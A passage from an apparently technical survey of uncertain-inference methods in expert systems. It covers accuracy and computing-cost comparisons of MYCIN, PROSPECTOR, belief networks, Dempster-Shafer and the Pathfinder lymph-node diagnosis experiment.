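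PROSPECTOR was usually accurate on the remaining networks, each tested with 25 combinations of evidence. Its average error was 0.014 when the two findings were independent of each other and 0.022 when they were associated. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 for independent findings and 0.083 for associated ones. Treating the findings as separate rules was more accurate than joining them with "and" or "or" in 119 of the 139 networks, including most of those with associated findings.

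The averages don't show that PROSPECTOR was most accurate when the findings hardly affected the conclusion, and became less accurate as their effect grew. Yadrick and colleagues built one example to resemble parts of PROSPECTOR's mineral exploration networks. In it, one rare finding raises the probability of a conclusion to 0.6, another raises it to 0.7, and the two together raise it to 0.95. PROSPECTOR's answers on this example were very inaccurate over a considerable range of evidence.

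### What tuning can and cannot repair

The researchers in these studies calculated each method's numbers from its published definitions, but people who build systems run test cases and adjust the numbers until the advice looks right. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore used a computer to find the best possible numbers for each method on each of 109 random networks. They compared MYCIN and PROSPECTOR with two simpler models. One is a linear equation that adds a weight for each finding to a starting value. The other stores the probability of the conclusion for each of the four combinations of findings and averages them, assuming that the findings are independent.

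| Method | Numbers to set | Average error after tuning | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Four-combination model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

(Errors are root mean squares, which weight large misses more heavily than a plain average does.)

MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and the linear equation were equally accurate overall and failed on the same networks. All three do well when the effects of the findings add up. For example, if a conclusion has a probability of 0.1 with neither finding and 0.3 with either one alone, addition predicts 0.5 with both. If the true probability with both is 0.9, as it might be when a fault needs two conditions at once, each method's error is about 0.05 according to the formulas that Wise and colleagues fitted. The extra numbers in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did not make them more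 flexible than the linear equation.

The results support the claim that choosing between these two methods makes little difference to accuracy. So does a study by Richard Tong and colleagues, which Henrion summarises. They tried 12 variants of the fuzzy formulas in one rule base, and all the variants without sudden jumps did reasonably well. The claim does not hold when the comparison includes a method that can represent findings acting together.

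That method becomes less convenient as the number of findings grows. It needs only four numbers for two findings, one for each combination, but ten findings have 1,024 combinations. Wise and colleagues suggest that a builder could leave out the combinations that add nothing to the separate effects.

The four-combination model outperformed PROSPECTOR even on problems that satisfied PROSPECTOR's assumptions. In *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, Wise (2013) tested both on distributions in which the findings were exactly conditionally independent, as PROSPECTOR assumes. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with the standard, and 0 meant doing no better than the linear equation. PROSPECTOR's score rose from 0.07 on random distributions to 0.52 on the conditionally independent ones. The four-combination model's score rose from 0.86 to 0.90, even though the conditionally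 independent distributions violated its assumption.

This error comes from the straight-line interpolation that PROSPECTOR uses when a user is unsure of a finding. When the evidence is certain and its assumptions are met, PROSPECTOR is exact. However, 21 of the 25 combinations in the test contained at least one finding with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A program whose users nearly always answer yes or no would show much less of this error. The experiment shows that checking a method's independence assumptions, as the mathematical critics did, is not enough to predict its accuracy.

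### How fair the comparison is

The standard used to score the methods is itself a form of probability, so a supporter of another method could reject the scores. Wise and Henrion answer with a 1980 proof by Shore and Johnson that any way of completing and updating a distribution gives the same result as maximum entropy if it meets a few consistency conditions, such as giving the same answer when the same information is rephrased. But someone who thinks, as Walley does, that the rules do not justify any single distribution has no reason to accept that the distribution should be completed at all.

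This objection is strongest against the reactor test. Its eleven rules leave almost all of the distribution unspecified, so a method can fill the gaps differently without contradicting the expert. Maximum entropy also assumes independence wherever the rules don't specify a connection, which gives the independence formulas an advantage. The objection is weaker against the McDonnell Douglas studies, which start with complete distributions and need minimum cross-entropy only for uncertain evidence.

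The translation between scales also affects the scores. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1, Wise and Henrion's straight-line conversion turns a certainty factor of 0.5 into a probability of 0.55. Heckerman's conversion treats the same factor as a likelihood ratio of 2, which gives 0.18. MYCIN's builders came to see the factors as partly measuring how important it is to act, and under that interpretation neither figure is right. MYCIN also chose treatments by comparing factors, so halving all of them might have changed little. Tuning avoids the need to translate the inputs, because the computer can choose whatever numbers work best, but the researchers still have to interpret the output as a probability.

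*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) compares the diagnostic accuracy of three models on 20 published cases of actual patients. One of the models is equivalent to MYCIN's formula for combining rules.

All the simulated problems were small, and Wise leaves open whether errors cancel or build up when a program links many rules.

The most serious limitation for a builder is that the simulations used correct inputs, when the simpler methods were meant to help where such inputs are hard to get. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, describe the tuning studies as showing the methods' limitations "under optimal conditions", and then test what happens when people supply the numbers. A formula with an error of 0.05 at its best may still give better advice than an exact one if experts misjudge the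 exact method's inputs by 0.2.

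## What complexity results and running times show about computing cost

The simulations measured how much each formula's result differed from the right answer, but not how long a program takes to compute that result. In the foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Shortliffe recalls that researchers in medical artificial intelligence tried probability in the early 1970s and tended to abandon it for four reasons. Three concern knowledge: the independence assumptions, the number of probabilities to assess, and the difficulty of revising large tables of them. The fourth is the amount of computation that a rigorous method required.

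Certainty factors and simple Bayes both need little computation. Applying a MYCIN rule takes the same few operations whether the knowledge base has 50 rules or 5,000, and the 0.2 threshold let the program skip some rules. With 25 organisms and 50 findings, simple Bayes takes about 1,250 multiplications. The amount of computation is therefore no reason to prefer certainty factors to simple Bayes, and it counts only against methods that represent dependence between findings.

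A full joint distribution table is the extreme case. To find a probability, the program adds up every entry that agrees with the evidence. With thirty yes-or-no propositions, one of them known, it adds over 500 million entries. Henrion accepted that the table's exponential growth rules it out for practical systems. Rebuilding the full table from a belief network would be no faster, so the program has to calculate directly with the network's small tables.

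### Passing messages in a network without loops

Kim and Pearl's 1983 scheme does this for networks that have only one path between any two variables when the direction of the arrows is ignored. The original network for Mr Holmes's burglar alarm is an example. The scheme passes short lists of numbers, called messages, along the links.

Suppose both neighbours have called. Watson's call sends the alarm node the numbers 0.8 and 0.4, the probabilities of that call with and without an alarm. Mrs Gibbons's call sends 0.4 and 0.04. Multiplying the messages gives 0.32 if the alarm sounded and 0.016 if it did not. If an earthquake is so unlikely that we can ignore it, the probability of the two calls is

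- with a burglary: 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.305
- without a burglary: 0.01 × 0.32 + 0.99 × 0.016 = 0.019

The program sends these two numbers to the burglary node, where their ratio again multiplies the odds of a burglary by 16.

The earthquake node also sends the alarm node a message containing the current probability of an earthquake. If a doubtful newscast has raised this to 50 per cent, the figure without a burglary becomes 0.048, the average of 0.019 and the 0.077 that applies when an earthquake is certain. The multiplier for burglary then falls from 16 to about 6. The program has correctly treated the earthquake as a possible explanation for the alarm, which the chain of certainty factor rules could not do. At each node it used only that node's table and the messages from its neighbours.

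The network has five links, and one message in each direction along each link is enough to update all six variables. The work at a node depends mainly on the size of its table, which doubles with each additional direct cause. If no variable has many direct causes, the total time grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

### Loops and clusters

Now suppose that an earthquake can also prompt Mrs Gibbons to phone, whether or not she hears the alarm. The new arrow from the earthquake to her call creates a loop through the earthquake, the alarm and the call. Information about the earthquake can now travel by two routes, and the simple scheme would treat the two messages as separate evidence.

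*Probabilistic inference in multiply connected belief networks using loop cutsets* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1990) develops one remedy, which is to fix the value of a variable in the loop. The program passes messages once with the earthquake assumed true and once with it assumed false, then averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its case given the evidence. Each fixed yes-or-no variable doubles the number of runs, so a network that needs ten of them requires 1,024 runs.

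Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a different method in 1988, which removes loops by gathering variables into clusters:

1. Link every two variables that are direct causes of the same variable, then drop the arrowheads.
2. If a loop of four or more variables has no shortcut across it, add a link as a shortcut. Repeat until no such loop remains.
3. Form a cluster from each group of variables that all have links to one another, leaving out groups that lie inside a larger one. Store a table for each cluster.
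4. Connect the clusters in a tree, so that the clusters containing any given variable form an unbroken part of it.
5. Pass messages between neighbouring clusters, adding up over the variables that the two clusters do not share.

Holmes's network with the extra arrow has four clusters: burglary, earthquake and alarm; earthquake, alarm and Mrs Gibbons's call; earthquake and newscast; and alarm and Watson's call. Their tables have 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 24 entries, compared with 64 for the full distribution.

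The cost depends mostly on the largest cluster, because each yes-or-no variable added to it doubles its table. **Treewidth** is the number of variables in the largest cluster minus 1, when the added links are chosen to keep that cluster as small as possible. Holmes's network has a treewidth of 2. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) gives a small example with four variables in a ring. Adding a link between variables 1 and 3 gives the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, so the treewidth is 2.

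A longer ring has the same treewidth. Adding links from one variable to all the others divides a ring of 30 variables into 28 clusters of three, with 224 entries in all, whereas the full table has over a billion. The treewidth of a square grid grows with its size. A grid with 20 variables on each side has treewidth 20, although no variable has more than four neighbours. Its largest cluster has 21 variables and over two million entries. With 30 variables on each side, the largest cluster has over two billion entries.

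According to Kwisthout and colleagues, engineers commonly try to keep treewidth small by limiting the number of direct causes of each variable. This helps but isn't enough. If the arrows in the grid pointed right and down, each variable would have at most two direct causes, but treewidth would still grow with the size of the grid. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) finds that randomly generated networks also stop having bounded treewidth while they are still sparse.

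Van der Gaag and Bodlaender (1997), in *Comparing Loop Cutsets and Clique Trees in Probabilistic Inference*, examine the complexity of handling loops by clustering variables and by fixing the values of some of them. The computation needed for clustering need not grow faster, because a program could always add the fixed variables to every cluster of the network that remains, and it often grows much more slowly. If ten small loops lie in different parts of a network, clustering handles each one locally, while fixing a variable in each loop multiplies the computation for the whole network.

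### Why no method is fast on every network

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

Updating belief networks is hard in general, essentially because a network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)". Give A, B and C a probability of 0.5 each, add a node for each bracket that is true exactly when the bracket is, and add a final node that is true when both brackets are. Four of the eight combinations of A, B and C satisfy the formula, so the final node has a probability of 4/8 = 0.5. If no combination satisfied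 the formula, the probability would be 0. A program that could quickly update any belief network could therefore quickly tell whether any formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a hard problem in NP.

Nobody has proved that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

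An approximate answer would be good enough for most expert systems, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. They considered absolute approximations, which must be within a fixed distance ε of the true probability p, and relative approximations, which must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε).

The absolute standard is hard to meet because even a program that always gets within 0.4 of the true probability could solve the original problem. Suppose we give the program as evidence that a formula is true and ask for the probability that A is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true value is above 0.1, so some solution has A true. Otherwise the true value is at most 0.9, so some solution has A false. We then fix A at that value and repeat the step for B and each remaining variable. This finds a complete solution if there is one, and if the result fails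 a check, there is none.

### Sampling

People used approximate methods despite these proofs. In the logic sampling method that Henrion described in 1986, the program generates imaginary cases. For each case, it first picks values for the variables that have no causes, according to their probabilities, then picks values for their effects, and continues until every variable has a value. The share of cases in which a proposition is true estimates its probability. Loops need no special treatment, and the time per case is proportional to the size of the network.

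When there is no evidence to condition on, probabilities in a network are easy to approximate, because the standard error of an estimate from N cases is at most 0.5/√N, however large the network is. For a thousand cases, the standard error is at most 0.016.

Estimating a probability from simulated cases is hard when there is evidence, because the program has to discard every case that disagrees with what the user has observed. In the original version of Holmes's problem, both neighbours would call in only about 19,000 of a million simulated cases, and only about 30 of those would include a burglary. The resulting estimate of the probability of a burglary, 0.0016, could easily be off by a fifth. With twenty independent findings that each have a probability of 0.1, only one case in 10²⁰ would be usable.

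Later methods use evidence more efficiently. Chavez and Cooper (2022, first published in 1990) describe their randomised scheme in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* as efficient in many circumstances. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a polynomial-time method with a guaranteed relative error for networks without extreme probabilities. For each value of each variable, the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across the possible states of the variable's direct causes must not grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.

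In Holmes's network, the rule from newscast to earthquake has a certainty factor of 0.9998, which corresponds to a ratio of 5,000. If newscasts never reported an earthquake that hadn't happened, the ratio would be infinite and the guarantee would no longer apply. Networks that encode formulas use probabilities of zero and one, which is why they are so hard. Huggins concludes that near-certain relationships cause the difficulty. An expert system that mixes strict logical rules with uncertain ones can therefore be harder to sample than one whose rules are all uncertain.

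### The hypothesis behind the 2010 result

Clustering is fast only when treewidth is small. Kwisthout and colleagues argued in 2010 that no method can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether a logical formula with three items in each bracket has a solution takes time that grows at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant greater than 1.

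Kwisthout and colleagues start from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving values to variables so that every linked pair has an allowed combination. Dániel Marx had shown that the hypothesis rules out fast methods for such problems when treewidth is large. Kwisthout and colleagues turn any such problem into a belief network. Each constraint becomes a node that depends on its two variables and is true when their combination of values is allowed. Further nodes combine the constraints with "and", so that the last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when the problem has a solution.

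Making all the constraints direct causes of one "and" node would create a huge cluster. Arranging a series of "and" nodes along the tree of clusters avoids this and raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast inference method for large treewidth would then solve constraint problems faster than the hypothesis allows.

In October 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be false. As Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an OpenAI paper gives an algorithm for formulas with any fixed number of items per bracket. Its running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

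2^O(n log log n / √log n)

which eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. A Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 2010 paper's argument that efficient inference requires bounded treewidth has therefore lost its support. Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make the results that researchers derived from it false. They are now unproved. The conversion from constraint problems to belief networks remains valid, because it does not use the hypothesis.

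*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012, first published in 2008) shows a similar result under different assumptions. In any family of graphs with growing treewidth, some choices of numbers in the tables make inference time grow faster than any power of the treewidth, even if all variables are yes-or-no. The result is for networks without arrows, but a belief network can imitate such a network by giving each linked pair of variables a common effect and treating that effect as observed.

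Their main proof makes two assumptions. The first, a stronger form of P ≠ NP, is that the hardest problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution even if the program receives a hint that depends only on the length of the problem. The second was a conjecture about graphs. Every graph of large enough treewidth can be reduced to a g-by-g grid by deleting and merging parts of it, and the conjecture was that a treewidth polynomial in g is enough. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved this in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also derived sharper lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but those bounds are no longer supported.

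The refutation does not make any program faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat the method that practical programs use for such formulas. Cooper's proof of NP-hardness is still valid because it did not depend on the hypothesis.

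### What a worst case says about one network

NP-hardness describes how computing time grows with size for the hardest networks, not how long any particular network takes. Holmes's network belongs to an NP-hard class of problems, yet a person can solve it with a pocket calculator. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022, first published in 1991) describes the worst case as exponential only when the type of network and the choice of evidence are both unrestricted. Exact methods take much less time for some types of network.

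Even an NP-hard problem may not require exponential time. The 1991 paper acknowledges in a footnote that no one has formally proved that NP-hard problems require it, and the algorithm of 2026 solves one of the standard hard problems in less than exponential time.

A builder can estimate the cost of a given network before running it by clustering its variables and adding up the table sizes. Finding the best clusters is itself NP-hard, but a reasonable set is easy to find and gives an upper limit on the cost. If the tables fit in memory, exact computation is practical despite the hardness theorem. If they don't, the builder can simplify the graph or use sampling.

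The theorem is also a poor argument for certainty factors. Their formulas are fast because they don't solve the problem that Cooper proved hard, as the earthquake example showed. A builder willing to accept such an approximation could instead delete weak links from a belief network until it runs fast enough, and would then know which dependences the program ignores.

### The cost of Dempster's rule

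Belief functions come to require a lot of computation because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of possibilities. If two bodies of evidence each put some support on all 1,023 non-empty sets of ten possible diseases, Dempster's rule has to multiply over a million pairs. With twenty diseases, the number is about a trillion. Individual findings usually support only one or two sets, but each new finding can double the number of sets with support.

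In 1981 Jeffrey Barnett showed how to avoid this growth when every finding supports either a single hypothesis or its negation. The program first combines all the findings about each hypothesis separately. This leaves three numbers for hypothesis i: the support for it, pᵢ, the support against it, cᵢ, and the uncommitted remainder, rᵢ. The final support for hypothesis i is

K × (pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) + rᵢ × the product of cⱼ)

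where both products run over all the other hypotheses and K rescales the results after conflicting evidence has been discarded. The first term covers the case where the evidence points directly to i and to nothing else. The second covers the case where it rules out every alternative.

Suppose there are three possible diseases. The evidence supports the first to degree 0.6 and counts against the other two to degrees 0.7 and 0.5. None of the evidence conflicts, so K is 1, and the combined support for the first disease is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.74. For twenty diseases, the program needs 60 numbers instead of a table of over a million subsets.

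Barnett's method is as fast as certainty factors, but it loses the theory's main attraction, the ability to represent support for any set of hypotheses. It handles only single hypotheses and their negations. In Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice example, which has four possible diseases, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" is neither, so the method cannot represent support for it.

### From INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT

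INTERNIST-1, the University of Pittsburgh's program for internal medicine, shows how the same trade-off looks on a large medical problem. Its knowledge base lists the findings associated with each disease and uses three kinds of score:

- The **evoking strength**, from 0 to 5, expresses how strongly a finding suggests the disease.
- The **frequency**, from 1 to 5, expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding.
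- The **import**, from 1 to 5, belongs to the finding alone and expresses how badly it needs an explanation.

The program converts the scores into points. A disease gains points for each present finding it can explain, according to the evoking strength. It loses points for each expected finding that is absent, according to the frequency, and for each present finding it leaves unexplained, according to the import. These are simple additions, so a program can score hundreds of diseases quickly. But the total is not a probability and has no clear meaning outside the program.

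Around 1990 a group that included Michael Shwe, Heckerman, Henrion and Cooper converted the knowledge base of QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, into a belief network called QMR-DT. The network has about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, with arrows only from diseases to findings. A patient can have several diseases at once. The group assumed that diseases occur independently and used the noisy-OR model, in which each disease can produce a finding on its own.

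Clustering is impractical on such a network. If fifty diseases can cause a finding, the finding and its fifty causes must share a cluster, and its table would have over two quadrillion entries. Heckerman's 1989 Quickscore algorithm instead uses a property of noisy-OR: a finding is absent only if every disease the patient has fails to cause it. The probability of its absence is therefore a product with one term per disease, so the algorithm can handle each disease separately, and absent findings add little computation.

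For findings that are present, the program works with the probabilities of absence. Suppose disease A has a prior of 0.1 and disease B a prior of 0.2. A causes fever with probability 0.8 and a rash with probability 0.5, while B causes them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If nothing else causes either finding:

- p(no fever) = (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.828
- p(no rash) = (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.874
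- p(neither) = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.783

The probability that both findings are present is 1 − 0.828 − 0.874 + 0.783 = 0.081. Repeating the calculation with A known to be present, and multiplying by A's prior, gives 0.045. Dividing this by 0.081 gives A a probability of 0.55.

The calculation has four terms, one for each subset of the two findings, and m present findings require 2^m terms. Each term needs one multiplication per disease, so the work doubles when the number of diseases doubles, but it also doubles with each additional present finding. If a case with 10 present findings took one second, a case with 20 would take 17 minutes and one with 30 would take 12 days. Quickscore therefore made exact diagnosis practical for patients with few present findings. Difficult cases in internal medicine often have many, and a program needs approximation for these.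 INTERNIST-1 uses additions, which take about the same time for both kinds of patient.

### Exact inference as a ready-made tool

Until the end of the 1980s, a builder who wanted exact inference in a belief network usually had to program it. In 1989, researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark presented HUGIN, which removed the need for this programming, as EMYCIN had done for certainty factors. HUGIN grew out of work on MUNIN, a network for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases. The builder draws the graph and fills in the tables, and HUGIN forms the clusters and passes the messages. In 2010, Kwisthout and colleagues reported that most tools for belief networks used this method or a variant of it.

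HUGIN removed the programming work and let the builder see early whether a network was too large to compile, although computing time still grew with treewidth as before. This weakened two of the practical arguments for certainty factors, ease of implementation and computing time, at least for networks with small clusters.

By then large probabilistic systems had also begun to work. Pathfinder, which diagnoses lymph node diseases, covers more than 60 diagnoses and more than 100 findings. In his foreword to Heckerman's book, Shortliffe writes that researchers in the 1970s would not have used probability for a problem of this size. Pathfinder assumes that a patient has only one of the diseases, so a single variable with about 60 values can represent them. Allowing any combination of 60 diseases would have meant 2^60 possibilities. The assumption suits a pathologist examining one tissue sample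 better than an internist whose patient may have several illnesses.

### Uncertainty estimates from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the computation needed for an uncertainty estimate depends on how much text the model has to produce. Asking the model to state a confidence, such as "80 per cent", adds only a few tokens.

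Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next token anyway. However, they apply to wordings rather than claims. If a model divides its probability evenly between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording gets at most 0.5, even though both give the same answer.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The program asks the same question several times, groups the answers that have the same meaning, and reports the share in the largest group. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair adds 45 comparisons. As in logic sampling, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. If the model would give a certain answer half the time, the share among ten samples has a standard error of 0.16, and halving that error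 takes forty samples.

More samples reduce only this random error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a share of 1.0 regardless of the number of samples. Repeated sampling therefore measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a builder still needs questions with known answers to measure how often the consistent ones are right.

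## Comparisons in which one expert supplied knowledge to several methods

Simulations and complexity results leave out the person who supplies the knowledge. In the late 1980s, two projects each worked with one expert to build several systems for one real problem. One project dealt with diagnosing lymph node diseases and the other with treating root disorders in apple trees. Because the expert was the same within each project, differences in the systems' advice came mostly from the method and the questions the builders asked.

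### How Pathfinder came to use Bayes' theorem

Pathfinder began in 1983 as a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California. It advises surgical pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope and tell the patient's physician which disease they see. Heckerman, who developed Pathfinder's probability models, cites cancer studies in which general pathologists disagreed with lymph-node specialists up to half the time. One specialist, Bharat Nathwani, supplied the program's medical knowledge.

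The earliest version had rules but no way to represent uncertainty. For the next version, the group planned to copy the scoring method of INTERNIST-1, so Nathwani gave an evoking strength and a frequency, both between 0 and 1, for each pair of disease and finding. Some members then argued for a more principled way to combine the numbers. Dempster-Shafer theory was popular in the group, so the group treated each evoking strength as support for a disease, combined the strengths with Dempster's rule and ignored the frequencies.

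Nathwani kept insisting that his frequencies were much more reliable than his evoking strengths. When the group looked again, they saw that a frequency was the probability of a finding given a disease, and that an evoking strength was close to the probability of a disease given a finding. They replaced the evoking strengths Nathwani had judged directly with ones calculated from the frequencies and the prior probabilities of the diseases.

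Simple Bayes needs only these frequencies and priors, so the group could try it without asking for anything more. In a reissue of the 1988 paper *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013) recalls that the group changed the formula one day without telling Nathwani, who was running test cases. After several cases, Nathwani exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

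By Heckerman's account, this episode was an informal change in the middle of testing, with no record of how the two formulas did on the same cases. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz nevertheless call it a blinded study in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*. It does show that an expert could notice a change of formula in a large system, which many researchers at the time thought unlikely. Heckerman then ran a formal experiment to check.

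### Three methods on the same numbers

The experiment covered 51 diseases and more than 130 findings, most of them patterns visible under a microscope. All three methods used the same priors and the same probabilities of findings given diseases, and assumed that each patient has exactly one of the diseases.

One method was simple Bayes. Another, **odds-likelihood**, updates with likelihood ratios as PROSPECTOR does, which is equivalent to using certainty factors. The last, which Heckerman calls **naive Dempster-Shafer**, takes the probability of the disease given each finding alone and combines these probabilities as if they were separate pieces of support. For findings f₁, f₂ and so on, the belief in disease d is 1 − (1 − p(d | f₁)) × (1 − p(d | f₂)) × …

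Results from the last two methods do not normally add up to 1 across the diseases, so Heckerman rescaled them.

Nathwani found likelihood ratios much harder to judge than the probability of a finding given a disease, so Heckerman calculated the ratios instead of asking for them. The difficulty is understandable with 51 diseases, because to judge how common a finding is in patients without a given disease, an expert has to average over the other 50, weighting each by how common it is. A geologist asked about a single type of ore deposit has a somewhat different task.

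The earlier example of three equally likely diseases shows how the methods differ. Each of two findings has a probability of 0.8 in disease A, 0.5 in B and 0.1 in C. If both are present, the methods give these results:

| Disease | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood | Naive Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the pathologist also reports a third finding that never occurs in A and occurs half the time in B and C, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood both drop A to zero and give B 0.96. The naive method still ranks A first, with 0.37 against 0.36 for B, because it assigns zero support to a disease that a finding rules out, which leaves the disease's earlier total unchanged.

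The naive method also counts the prior again with every finding. If a disease has a prior of 0.1 and ten findings are irrelevant to it, each still contributes a support of 0.1. Together they raise the belief to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 before rescaling.

### Measuring a wrong diagnosis in micromorts

Counting correct diagnoses treats all errors as equal, but some matter far more than others. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. But if Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a viral infection, treatment comes late, and the patient's chance of a cure falls from 90 per cent to under 20 per cent.

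Heckerman therefore scored the methods with decision theory. For each combination of true disease and reported disease, Nathwani rated how bad the situation would be if he were the patient. For serious outcomes, he stated what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept in exchange for being healthy again. These chances are measured in **micromorts**, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

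For minor outcomes, Nathwani stated a sum of money, which Heckerman converted into micromorts. Nathwani's answers about small risks implied that he would pay about $10 to avoid one micromort. He would pay $100 to avoid an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so it counted as 10 micromorts. The conversion works only for small risks. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a one in ten thousand chance of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million.

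With 51 diseases, there are 2,601 combinations of true and reported disease. Nathwani grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook into 26 classes, which reduced the combinations to 676. The work took him about 20 hours with two people trained in decision analysis.

Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathology resident examined the slides and recorded the findings. Nathwani saw only these findings, so he had the same information as the program. He first assigned probabilities to the diseases. He then saw the three methods' results in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it reflected his beliefs, and assigned probabilities again. These final probabilities served as the standard.

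Each method's score is the expected harm of its diagnosis minus the expected harm of the best available diagnosis, both calculated from Nathwani's final probabilities. Heckerman weighted the cases by how common each disease is.

### What the experiment found

The comparison left out two cases in which Nathwani found the list of findings confusing and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood gave every disease a probability of zero. Leaving them out was reasonable for comparing the formulas, but it removed two complete failures of the Bayesian methods that a user would have run into.

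| Method | Cases with the best diagnosis (of 24) | Average extra loss (micromorts) | Average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The naive method's extra loss exceeded that of simple Bayes by almost 10,000 micromorts, or about a 1 per cent additional chance of death. A permutation test, which measures how often randomly shuffling the scores would produce a difference at least this large, gave a significance level of 0.004. The losses varied widely from case to case because most were zero and a few were very large.

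The comparison between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood is much less clear. Their diagnoses did equally well on the score that reflects the patient's interests, and Nathwani's preference for simple Bayes had a significance level of 0.07. Heckerman calls this significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Henrion and colleagues later wrote that the Bayesian version significantly outperformed both certainty factors and belief functions in this study. That claim is too strong if odds-likelihood stands for certainty factors.

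The difference in ratings has a mathematical explanation. Suppose three diseases are equally likely, and each of ten findings has a probability of 0.8 in the first, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. If all ten are present, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. Odds-likelihood ranks the diseases correctly but gives the first far too low a probability, 0.57, and the second 0.43. This happens because it compares each disease with the average of the other two, so every finding also counts as evidence for the second disease. With still more such findings, both probabilities approach one half.

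Nathwani preferred the flatter results in 5 of the 24 cases. Pathfinder had combined obviously related findings into one, such as the size and the distribution of areas of dead cells, but subtler dependences remained. Simple Bayes counted the shared information twice and gave overconfident results. Odds-likelihood also counted it twice, but its flattening partly cancelled the error, much as MYCIN's two faults partly cancelled each other in Wise's simulations.

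Heckerman also tried simple Bayes with a better decision rule, which chose the diagnosis with the least expected harm instead of the most probable disease. This reduced the extra loss only from 831 to 811 micromorts, because in 20 of the 24 cases, 95 per cent of the probability already fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook.

Heckerman warns against applying the results to other fields. The study's only expert, Nathwani, supplied the probabilities, the values placed on outcomes and the standard of comparison. The experiment therefore measures how well each formula reproduces Nathwani's judgment from those numbers, not how often the diagnosis was correct.

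The result is also weak evidence against the Dempster-Shafer theory. Heckerman describes the variant as the work of novices and "fraught with difficulties". The variant cannot represent evidence against a disease, though the theory can, as Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice example showed. Someone who knew the theory well would have built a different system. But capable researchers at a leading laboratory built this one, so its failure is some evidence that builders can easily go wrong with a method whose numbers have no familiar meaning.

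### Problems with the numbers themselves

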